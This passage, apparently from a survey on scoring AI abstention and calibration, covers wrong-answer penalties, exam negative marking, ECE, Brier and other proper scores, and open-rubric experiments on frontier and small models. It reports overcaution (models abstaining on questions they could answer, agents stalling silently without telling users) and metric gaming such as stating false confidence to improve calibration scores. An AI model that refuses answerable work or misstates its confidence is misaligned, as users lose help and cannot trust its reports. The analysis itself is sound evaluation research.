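| TruthRL | 34.9 | 11.5 | 59.8 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 66.8 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL is the best of the three when L is between about 0.5 and 1.5. Above that, TruthRL does better because it is more cautious. On the other three question sets that Gao and colleagues used for this model, KARL stays ahead of TruthRL until L reaches about 2.8, 3.4 and 9. Their claim of a better trade-off therefore holds for moderate values of L, but not for a user to whom errors are very damaging.

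An and Xu's own measure compares a trained model with its version from before training. They call a question "known" if the earlier version answered it correctly and "unknown" if it didn't, then count the trained model's responses.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Unknown questions | not counted | N₄ | N₅ |

From these counts they calculate two F1 scores, one for answering and one for abstaining, and take the harmonic mean:

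- Answering: 2N₁ ÷ (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)
- Abstaining: 2N₅ ÷ (2N₅ + N₃ + N₄)

Always answering and always abstaining both score zero when the test contains known and unknown questions, which fixes the main weakness of Rely. But N₃ and N₄ enter both formulas in the same way, so the measure penalizes abstaining on a known question as much as giving a false answer to an unknown one. A pharmacist would probably object to treating those errors as equal. The table also omits correct answers to questions that the earlier version got wrong. On a test with only unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains has an answering score of zero divided by zero, so An and Xu use only the abstaining score in that case. They acknowledge that the measure suits only training methods, because it requires knowing what the model knew beforehand.

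### Effective reliability

Research on questions about images has mostly stated the penalty for wrong answers explicitly. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) defines effective reliability, which gives credit for a correct answer, deducts a penalty *c* for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention. This is the basic rule with *c* in place of L. In the paper's experiments, every model scored higher when it could abstain than when it had to answer every question, even at *c* = 1.

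A high penalty for wrong answers makes the measure demanding. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) sets the penalty *c* as high as 100, at which answering raises the expected score only if the system is more than 99% certain. On two of its image sets, none of the fixed policies it tested scored above zero at *c* = 10 or *c* = 100, so a system that abstained on everything would have done at least as well.

When the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is this large, a few faulty reference answers can also decide the result. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have problems such as ambiguity or conflicting sources. If a system answered every question truthfully and the benchmark marked those 3% wrong, it would score 97 − 3L per 100 questions, which falls below zero once L passes 32. Faulty labels mattered less in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, where they changed scores slightly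 when the penalty was high but did not change the rankings. Even so, a benchmark can't test for 99% certainty if its reference answers are only 97% reliable.

### Negative marking in exams

Examiners deducted marks for wrong answers long before AI researchers did, though usually with a much smaller penalty. The common formula deducts 1/(n − 1) of a mark on a question with n options, so a blind guess earns nothing on average, and a candidate who can rule out even one option should guess. With four options, L is 1/3 and t is 25%. According to *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), India's engineering entrance exam uses this rule for single-answer questions, awarding 3 marks for a correct answer and deducting 1 for a wrong one.

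The penalty is small because examiners use it to remove the noise that lucky guesses add to a measure of knowledge, and nobody acts on a candidate's wrong answers. A threshold of 25% is usually far too low for an AI system whose users do act on its answers.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied this formula to 31 language models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, and the resulting rankings correlated highly with those from plain accuracy. This is expected, because the models rarely abstained on the two easier benchmarks, and when no model abstains, the marks are a simple rescaling of accuracy and produce the same ranking.

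Under negative marking, two human candidates with the same knowledge can get different marks because one dislikes risk and skips questions the other would guess. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* tested this with practice questions from an American history exam. Everyone answered every question when wrong answers carried no penalty, but with a penalty, women answered significantly fewer than men, despite having similar knowledge and confidence. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Diez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, also found that women answered fewer questions than men in a high-stakes professional exam. After the examiners cut the number of options and lowered the penalty, the gap closed among candidates who answered most of the questions.

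The effect on results may be small, however. In a VoxEU column, the economists Akyol, Key and Krishna describe their study of Turkey's university entrance exam, which had five options per question and a quarter-mark penalty for wrong answers. A candidate indifferent to risk should answer whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. They estimate that high-ability men answered when that chance was above about 26%, and women when it was above about 27%. Skipping a question with a 25% chance of success loses only a sixteenth of a mark on average, and in their simulations they found almost no effect on the share of men among the top scorers. Raising the penalty to a full mark would have improved the exam's precision about as much as lengthening it from 45 questions to 70. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, a field experiment with more than 500 economics students in Spain, also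 found that penalties did not harm women.

Giving candidates points for blank answers leaves the same problem, because they still have to choose between a sure score and a gamble. Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that a rule can be neutral between men and women only if it scores blank and wrong answers equally, but such a rule measures only accuracy and so rewards guessing.

This objection is weaker for AI systems. Examiners want to measure knowledge, so a candidate's caution interferes with the measurement. But an AI system's caution affects everyone who uses the system, so a reliability score should take it into account. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge alone can also report the system's accuracy when it has to answer every question.

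### Whether an abstention deserves zero, a reward or a charge

Much of the disagreement about what an abstention should earn disappears when scores are put on the same scale. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), for example, gives a model a fixed reward of up to 1 for stopping. The reward represents the value of the fallback, such as passing the question to someone else. If a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns 0, that reward is t.

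Scoring abstentions as zero has a practical advantage, because any system that scores above zero is then more useful than one that never answers. Rewarding abstentions makes this comparison harder to see. If abstaining earns 0.75, Systems A and B both score 79.5% and a system that never answers scores 75%, so a reader who doesn't know the rule might think all three are fairly good.

The best argument for rewarding abstention is that some questions have no answer. If a photograph is too blurred to read, saying so is the correct response, and it seems odd to score it zero, the same as an abstention on a clear photograph. *Lost in Contrast* therefore also reports "decision utility", which gives a full point for an abstention that the test's labels support. The two measures can rank methods differently. Full credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions is reasonable, provided the evaluator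 also reports results on answerable ones.

Some training methods make the reward for abstaining depend on whether the model could have answered correctly. Gao and colleagues had found that a fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error could push a model into abstaining on everything. Their method, KARL, samples several responses to each question and gives an abstention +1 if none of them is correct and −1 if at least one is. This has the same effect as a smaller penalty for errors. If KARL samples eight responses and the other seven all attempt an answer, answering earns more on average than abstaining once the model's chance of being right passes about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward.

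*TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining more gradually, from +1 when every attempt fails, through 0 when half succeed, to −1 when all succeed. It criticises the fixed reward for setting the threshold at 50% however hard the question is. But its own reward has the same threshold, because abstaining still earns more than answering when the success rate is below 50% and less when it is above. The varying reward changes only how much the model loses by choosing wrongly between the two.

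The argument for penalizing abstention is that the user asked for something and didn't get it. How much this harms the user depends partly on how the system abstains. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back from actions that they shouldn't take. In 17.8% of the runs where holding back was right, the agent took no critical action but gave no sign that anything was wrong. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because a silent stall leaves the user with "nothing to act on". Giving them half credit hardly changed the ranking of the 17 models. Full credit changed it more, and raised one model, Kimi K2.5, by 24 percentage points on the benchmark's main measure. Counting silent runs as failures seems right for most users. A message such as "I can't do this because the account is locked" lets the user fix the problem at once, when they might otherwise wait an hour before checking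 on the agent.

When a model abstains more for some groups of users than for others, the harm depends on the reason. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of a model that abstains on medical questions in Swahili. If the model is worse at Swahili, abstaining protects its users from errors, although they still go without answers. If it abstains more in Swahili on questions that are no harder for it, they lose answers that would have been right. An overall score doesn't show which of these is happening, so the paper recommends reporting abstention rates and selective accuracy for each language, using questions of matched difficulty.

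## Scoring stated probabilities, where vagueness can look like calibration

A system that states how likely each answer is to be right lets users choose their own thresholds, such as 50% for a student or 95% for a pharmacist. For this to work, the probabilities must be accurate and must differ between easy and hard questions. The most widely used measure of their quality tests only whether they are accurate.

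### Calibration error and the Brier score

That measure is expected calibration error (ECE). *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as follows. The evaluator groups answers that have the same stated probability, then finds the gap between that probability and the share of the group that is correct. ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size, so a perfect score is zero.

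The Brier score is the average of (*s* − *y*)², where *s* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Suppose two more systems, E and F, each answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right. E states 60% confidence every time, while F states 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the rest.

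| | Questions | Stated | Correct | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| System F, confident half | 500 | 90% | 85% | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| System F, doubtful half | 500 | 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.23 |

E has the better ECE, at 0 against 0.05. F has the better Brier score, at 0.18 against 0.24. To see why they disagree, the evaluator can split the Brier score into three parts:

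Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

"Reliability" here means only the average squared gap between stated probability and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it is high when the system separates questions it gets right from questions it gets wrong. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which doesn't depend on the stated probabilities.

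| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| System F | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

F loses 0.0025 for being slightly overconfident on one half and underconfident on the other, but gains 25 times as much for telling the halves apart. ECE measures only the overconfidence and underconfidence.

The difference matters to anyone who acts on the probabilities. Wilks explains in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that a forecast has economic value only if it sometimes changes what the user does. E's 60% never does, because a user will accept either all of its answers or none. If each error loses one point, E's user accepts every answer and scores 200, while F's user accepts only the confident half and scores 350. If each error loses three points, E's user accepts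 nothing and scores zero, while F's user still accepts the confident half and scores 200.

F's miscalibration does harm some users. Someone who needs an 88% chance of being right will accept F's confident answers, which are right only 85% of the time, and would have been better off with E. Someone with a threshold between 30% and 35% would also have been better off with E, because they will reject answers from F that are worth having. At every other threshold, F does at least as well as E.

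### Leaving out questions and choosing bins

A developer can also get a low ECE by measuring it only on the questions the system answered. If System B stated 90% confidence on each of its 300 answers and 270 were correct, its ECE on those answers is zero. Suppose it had also answered the 700 questions it declined, stating 80% confidence on each but getting only 47% right. Its ECE over all 1,000 questions would then be 0.23.

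Both figures are correct, and the first is the one that matters to a customer who will only ever see those 300 answers. But the first figure doesn't show that B gives low probabilities to answers that are likely to be wrong. A customer who lowered the cut-off to 75% would receive 700 more answers labelled "80%", most of them wrong. The full set of answers and probabilities behind a risk–coverage curve would reveal the problem.

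The other choice is how to group the answers. Systems may state many different probabilities, so evaluators usually sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Wide bins let opposite errors cancel. F's average stated probability is 60%, which is also its accuracy, so with a single bin its ECE falls from 0.05 to zero. A single bin would also give an ECE of zero to a system that stated 90% on half the questions, where it was right 35% of the time, and 30% on the other half, where it was right 85% of the time. With a separate bin for each half, that system's ECE is 0.55.

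Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If E added a different random amount, around a millionth, to each of its stated probabilities, every answer would form its own group, with an accuracy of either 0% or 100%. The gap between stated probability and accuracy would be about 0.4 for each correct answer and 0.6 for each wrong one, so E's ECE would jump from 0 to about 0.48 although nothing useful had changed. Gokul and colleagues say some researchers prefer smoother measures partly because of this sensitivity to tiny changes. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the bins, and two ECEs are comparable only if they use the same bins.

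### Hedging in weather forecasting

A scoring system can change the forecasts it is meant to assess. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the US Weather Bureau that a forecaster might choose forecasts to suit the score, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier observed that working out how different forecasts would affect the score is often easier than analysing the weather.

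Brier's remedy was the squared score now called the Brier score. The original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. In Brier's example of ten real forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Stating a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, the best result for a constant forecast, and stating 20% every time would have scored 0.44.

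Brier also recognized that calibration, a close match between forecast and observed frequencies, isn't enough to show that forecasts are useful, because it also matters how often the forecaster states probabilities near 0 or 1. Some of the score's first users disliked it, partly because it showed how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence.

In 1967, two years after rain probabilities became official forecasts across the United States, Allan Murphy and Ed Epstein published a note that gave "hedging" a precise definition. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* uses that definition, under which a forecaster hedges by stating any probability other than the one they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% hedges just as much by stating 100% as by stating 50%. A chatbot that replies "probably 1912" when it is unsure isn't hedging in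 this sense.

### What a proper score guarantees

A score is proper if a forecaster can't improve its expected value by hedging, and strictly proper if hedging always makes it worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the system states *s*, the expected score is

(*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The system controls only the first term, which is smallest when *s* equals *p*. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s saw such scores as a reward system for getting experts to state their judgements as probabilities.

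Other scores that look just as sensible, such as the average absolute difference between *s* and *y*, fail this test. Under that score, a system that is 60% sure has an expected loss of 0.48 if it states 60% but only 0.40 if it states 100%. Mitchell and Ferro show in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that a forecaster scored this way does best by stating 100% whenever the chance is above one half and 0% whenever it is below.

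Mitchell and Ferro also examine vague forecasts, such as "10–20% chance of rain". They prove that applying the Brier score to a range's midpoint is proper only if all the permitted ranges have the same width. Suppose a chatbot must choose between "low" (0–50%), "medium" (50–90%) and "high" (90–100%), whose midpoints are 25%, 70% and 95%. If it is 85% sure, the honest label is "medium", but 85% is closer to 95% than to 70%, so "high" has the better expected score. An evaluator can prevent this by using ranges of equal width or Mitchell and Ferro's corrected formula.

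However, Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a proper score that averages a separate result for each forecast can't give all unskilled forecasts the same expected value, so no single value marks zero skill. On a test where a system is right 60% of the time, always stating 60% scores 0.24, always stating 50% scores 0.25 and always stating 0% scores 0.60, though all three are equally uninformative. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled forecast. For a language model, that usually means always stating its overall accuracy as the probability.

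Language models can also exploit the fact that they choose the answers whose correctness they predict, whereas weather forecasters can't choose whether it rains. Like the agent that failed every task with zero confidence, a system that replied "banana" to every question and stated a 0% chance of being right would get a perfect ECE and Brier score of zero.

The Brier skill score, which is one minus the system's Brier score divided by that of a reference forecast, doesn't solve this problem if the reference forecast always states the system's own accuracy. E's skill score is zero. If E replied "banana" with 0% confidence to a random half of the questions, its accuracy would fall to 30% and its Brier score to 0.12. The reference score would be 0.21, so E's skill score would rise to 0.43. Reports of a language model's Brier score should also give its accuracy, or use a score that rewards both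 correct answers and accurate probabilities.

### When honest probabilities look worse

Under ECE, a system can improve its expected score by stating probabilities it doesn't believe. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities scores best, or nearly best, by stating them. They found that the existing calibration measures they examined were far from truthful.

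Their simplest example repeats three events: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and one that always happens. An honest forecaster states 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 rounds, the number of heads will typically differ from 150 by about seven, so the honest forecaster has a small expected calibration error (ECE). A strategic forecaster also states 50% for the coin. If the coin lands heads, it then states 50% for the impossible event, and if the coin lands tails, it states 50% for the certain event. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts come true, so its ECE is zero.

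It gets this perfect result by claiming to be unsure about 300 events whose outcomes it knew. Its Brier score is roughly 0.17, about twice the honest forecaster's 0.08.

This trick requires feedback after every forecast, which a model taking a benchmark doesn't normally get. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, describe one that needs no feedback, in which a forecaster replaces every stated probability with the average of them all. They prove that this never increases the error under ECE and the other calibration measures known before their work, whatever the outcomes. For example, system F's stated probabilities average 60%, so replacing them with their average would make F identical to E and reduce its ECE from 0.05 to zero.

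ECE without bins can heavily penalize honest forecasts. In another of Hartline and colleagues' examples, the true probabilities vary between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never states the same number twice, so its error is at least 1/3 however many forecasts it makes. If a forecaster always states 50%, its error shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows.

Their alternative, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), works as follows:

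1. Choose a boundary at random between 0 and 1 and sort the forecasts into those below it and those at or above it.
2. In each bin, add up *s* − *y* and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who states the true probabilities has an expected penalty that comes only from randomness in the outcomes, and misreporting can't reduce it. Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property because forecasters can change how much that randomness adds to their score by changing which forecasts share a bin.

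ATB's truthfulness removes the reward for vagueness but provides little reward for being informative. If F corrected its probabilities to 85% and 35%, its expected ATB on 1,000 questions drawn at random from the same mixture would be about 0.00018, against 0.00024 for always stating 60%. Both values approach zero as the number of questions grows. The uncorrected F would still score worse than E, as it should on a measure of calibration. ATB is therefore a better replacement for ECE than for the Brier score.

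In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) study measures that protect people who act on forecasts. One of these, U-Calibration, is the most that any such person could lose by following the forecasts instead of a single constant forecast. However, it gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao prove that when forecasts come one at a time, no measure can offer this protection, give low errors to correct forecasts and be truthful in every case. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random, as they probably do in practice. Qiao and Zhao propose a measure that is truthful to within a modest factor under this condition.

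Gokul and colleagues have since proved that no calibration measure for forecasts made one at a time can be exactly truthful if it also reliably separates calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. But they built measures under which the possible gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts, so the impossibility matters little in practice. Their construction includes adding a small amount of squared error, the quantity in the Brier score, to a calibration measure.

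Haghtalab and colleagues don't count squared error itself as a calibration measure, because it stays above zero even for a forecaster who states every probability correctly. That objection is fair when testing calibration alone. But the remaining error is an advantage when choosing between systems, because it shows how much the forecaster couldn't predict.

### From probabilities to abstentions

Stated probabilities can also show how a system would do if it abstained. Take the version of the penalty rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error, and suppose the system answers whenever *s* is at least *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score on a question is

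*sy* + (1 − *s*²)/2 = (1 + *y* − Brier)/2

where "Brier" is the squared error on that question. The Brier score therefore already measures how well a system's probabilities would guide abstention, for users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Mitchell and Ferro point to a more general result, that any proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted sum over thresholds.

The formula also adds *y*, which removes the reward for "banana". On this average, F scores 0.71 and E scores 0.68. The banana system scores 0.50, as does any other system that always states 0%.

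The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which Wu and colleagues propose, averages the version that gives 0 for an abstention and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. The result for each question is

- *s* if the answer is right
- *s* + ln(1 − *s*) if it is wrong

where ln is the natural logarithm. Stating 50% earns 0.50 or loses 0.19, while stating 90% earns 0.90 or loses 1.40. The expected value is highest when *s* is the true probability, so BAS is also proper.

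The two averages can rank systems differently because converting the first version into the second means dividing by 1 − *t*, which multiplies the weight of a 90% threshold by 10 and that of a 99% threshold by 100. BAS therefore represents users who care much more about confident errors. The table compares five systems on the same test.

| | ECE | Brier score | Average with reward *t* | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
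| System E | 0 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| System F | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 60% right, always states 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% right, always states 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −2.68 |
| Always "banana", states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The −2.68 depends on a cap. A wrong answer at 100% would lose infinitely many points, so Wu and colleagues treat anything above 99.99% as 99.99%, which limits the loss to 8.2 points per error. As with other large penalties, a few faulty reference answers can lower a score substantially. If 3% of them were wrong, a system that was always right and always certain would score 0.72 instead of 1.

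BAS penalizes underconfidence much less than overconfidence. Wu and colleagues give an example in which two models each get one answer right and one wrong. The first states 99.9% confidence both times, and the second states 0.1%. Both have a Brier score of 0.50, but the first has a BAS of −2.45 and the second just above zero. The milder penalty is reasonable if the user loses nothing when an answer goes unused, but a user with no other source of help might disagree.

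Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, every model had a BAS between 0.39 and 0.76. On SimpleQA, every score was negative, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini, so always stating 0% would have scored higher than every model. A system that states its true chances of being correct has an expected BAS of at least zero, so the negative scores show that the stated probabilities were badly misleading.

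BAS also separated models that scored almost the same on other measures. Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same ECE on SimpleQA (68.1% and 68.8%) and almost the same area under the risk–coverage curve. But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers came with confidence close to 100%. When the researchers instead asked Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, its BAS rose to −0.25, with little change in accuracy.

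They then recalibrated the models, using 1,000 questions with known answers to replace each stated confidence with one closer to the accuracy observed at that level. This removed a dangerous amount of overconfidence from Llama, whose ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5% and whose BAS rose to 0.024. But always stating 19.4%, the share of questions Llama got right, would have given it a BAS of 0.020. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, reached a BAS of 0.004 after recalibration, the same as a constant would have scored. Both models ended up with an excellent ECE, yet users could learn almost nothing from their probabilities about which answers to trust.

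### The Distributional Correctness Score

BAS and the Brier score use only the probability of the answer that the system gave. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for multiple-choice questions that uses the probabilities of all the options, including an added "I don't know". With the default settings, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

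DCS = (probability of the correct option − total probability of the wrong ones) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

The score runs from −1 to 1. Burns compares two models that both assign 40% probability to the correct option. One assigns 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other assigns 21% to wrong options and 39% to "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both would have the same accuracy, although the second is clearly less likely to mislead someone.

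A model that assigns all its probability to "I don't know" scores zero. Burns tested six small models, the largest with eight billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. Their average scores ranged from −0.22 to −0.08, so always choosing "I don't know" would have beaten all of them. On half the benchmarks, every model scored below zero.

Unlike BAS, DCS is not proper, and Burns intends this. Burns argues that a factual question has a fixed answer, so it makes no sense to ask a model how often each option is correct. This isn't convincing. A tumour is also already malignant or not when a doctor estimates the chances, and the estimate is useful because it describes what the doctor knows.

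Because DCS is not a proper scoring rule, a model can score higher by misstating its probabilities. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that one option is right and a 40% chance that another is. If it states those probabilities, its expected DCS is 0.04. If it puts 100% on the first option, its expected DCS is 0.20. When no option has more than a 50% chance, the model does best by putting 100% on "I don't know". Training a model on DCS would therefore push it towards complete certainty or complete abstention, and users would lose the probabilities in between.

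A model with a negative DCS can also raise its score by expressing more doubt on every question, whether or not it knows the answer. If it moved half of the probability it gave each option to "I don't know", its DCS would be a quarter of its previous value. Llama 3.2 3B's average would rise from −0.16 to −0.04, even though the model would be no better at telling which questions it could answer.

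## Testing whether models respond to the price, when prompted and when trained

In most tests, the evaluator applies the penalty for wrong answers after the model has replied, so the model can't take it into account. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. With a 75% threshold, for example, the question ends with an instruction to abstain if the chance of being correct is below 75%, and a note that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. When only accuracy counts, the instruction is to guess if unsure and never abstain.

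### What a visible price reveals

A model that declines a third of its questions may be weighing the chance of an error against the harm, or it may have learned in training to decline certain kinds of questions. Without a stated penalty for errors, nobody can say how many questions it should have declined. With one, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above t. An evaluator can therefore ask the same questions at several penalties and see whether the model answers fewer as the penalty rises. If it answers about as many as before, its caution is a habit learned in training.

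Kalai and colleagues give an example with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No price stated: correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| No price stated: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No price stated: no answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Told never to abstain: correct | 21.8% | 20.2% |

When no penalty for wrong answers is stated, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models must guess, GPT-5-mini moves slightly ahead, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more. GPT-5-mini also had good reason to abstain, because guessing added about 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions.

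Their main experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces false answers. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of 2025. With this method, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. The table shows average points per question, first without this consistency check and then with it. The last two columns give only the scores without the check, which Moon quotes from the study.

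| | No price stated, accuracy | L = 0 stated | L = 1 stated | L = 3 stated | L = 9 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

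When the questions state no error penalty, the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that result would reject it. When the questions state the penalty, L, the check raises every model's score, and Kalai and colleagues found the same at L = 3 and L = 9. Part of this increase comes from a change in the method, though. Abstaining is pointless when L is 0, so the model instead picks the better of its two answers. The check can also help when the model isn't told about the penalty. If the evaluator deducts a point for each error on the questions that state no penalty, the check raises Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

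Stating the penalty changed how the models answered. Without the check, Grok 4's score under a one-point penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the penalty, and the other three models also improved. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was instructed never to abstain, so by default it had been abstaining on about nine in every 100 questions that it would have answered correctly.

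The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored worse than the zero a model would get by never answering. A score of −1.50 at L = 9 means that Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on at least 17% of the questions, although it had been told to abstain on any question if it was less than 90% sure. SimpleQA's faulty reference answers, about 3% of the total, explain little of this, since they could lower a model's score by at most 0.30 points per question at L = 9. At L = 3 they could lower it by up to 0.12, and Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.05 below zero, so that result isn't clear evidence of overconfidence.

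Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom state a threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. A good result on an open rubric shows that a model can adjust its caution when told the stakes, but not that it will work out for itself that a question about a lift's capacity limit calls for more caution than one about an acronym. To test that, an evaluator would have to leave out the threshold and score each question according to its context.

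### Small models and the stated threshold

Moon gave Kalai and colleagues' rubric to 12 checkpoints of small open models with three to eight billion parameters. On 500 short factual questions, Moon varied the threshold and also tried adding a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions the models declined. For the bottom row, Moon applied the threshold outside the models, to an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right.

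| | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| External threshold | – | 54% | 83% | 96% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when errors were penalized more heavily. The results at 50% show that the extra line did not make the models follow the rubric, because they abstained about as often there as at 90%. An evaluator who tested only at 75% might miss this, since 91% is not far from the 83% abstention rate under the external threshold.

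Other small changes in wording affected abstention rates more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, without mentioning any threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

Moon then looked for decisions that contradict each other. A model might decline the Tay Bridge question when it needs to be 50% sure, then answer it when it needs to be 90% sure. Unless its estimate of its chance of being right has changed, at least one of those decisions breaks the rule. Without the extra line, each checkpoint made at least one such reversal across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions. The released version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may not break the rule, because the stated threshold could itself change a model's estimate.

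With the extra line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, mostly because the models declined nearly every question. A system that always abstains never reverses a decision and never answers more as the threshold rises, so it passes both checks.

A model might ignore the threshold because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right. Moon tested this by showing a model one of its own answers, telling it that the answer had, say, a 70% chance of being correct, giving it the rubric and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that followed the rule would give this answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the checkpoints averaged 0.037, or 0.182 when the prompt described an abstract quiz with no actual question. Poor self-knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the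 whole explanation. The test is imperfect, though, because some models gave their own estimate about as much weight as the number in the prompt.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

For the external threshold, each model answered every question and then gave P(True), its estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert P(True) into a more realistic probability, and counted the answer as given only if that probability was above t, so coverage can't rise as t rises. The table gives average points per 100 questions.

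| | t = 50% (L = 1) | t = 75% (L = 3) | t = 90% (L = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric with the extra line | 5 | 3 | −5 |
| External threshold | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The external threshold clearly did better at 50%, where it let through 46% of the answers, compared with only 7% for the extra line. This was probably because it let through more answers rather than better ones. When Moon used P(True) to select only as many answers as the models themselves had given, the selected answers were just two to four percentage points more accurate than the models' own, a difference that chance could explain.

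These results depend on calibrating with questions like those in the test. Moon calibrated the external threshold on one question set, TriviaQA, and tested it on another, PopQA. At t = 75%, the system answered 29% of the questions, and the average score implies that only about half of those answers were right. It scored about −26 points per 100 questions, whereas a system that never answered would have scored zero. When calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, it withheld too many answers but still scored above zero. Anyone who relies on an external threshold therefore needs labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask.

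Moon's findings don't cover frontier models. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters. In three families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. With the rubric alone, OLMo 2 32B scored 33 points per 100 questions at L = 3, well above the score for constant abstention. The study also used only short factual questions and varied the threshold in only one wording.

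### Larger models

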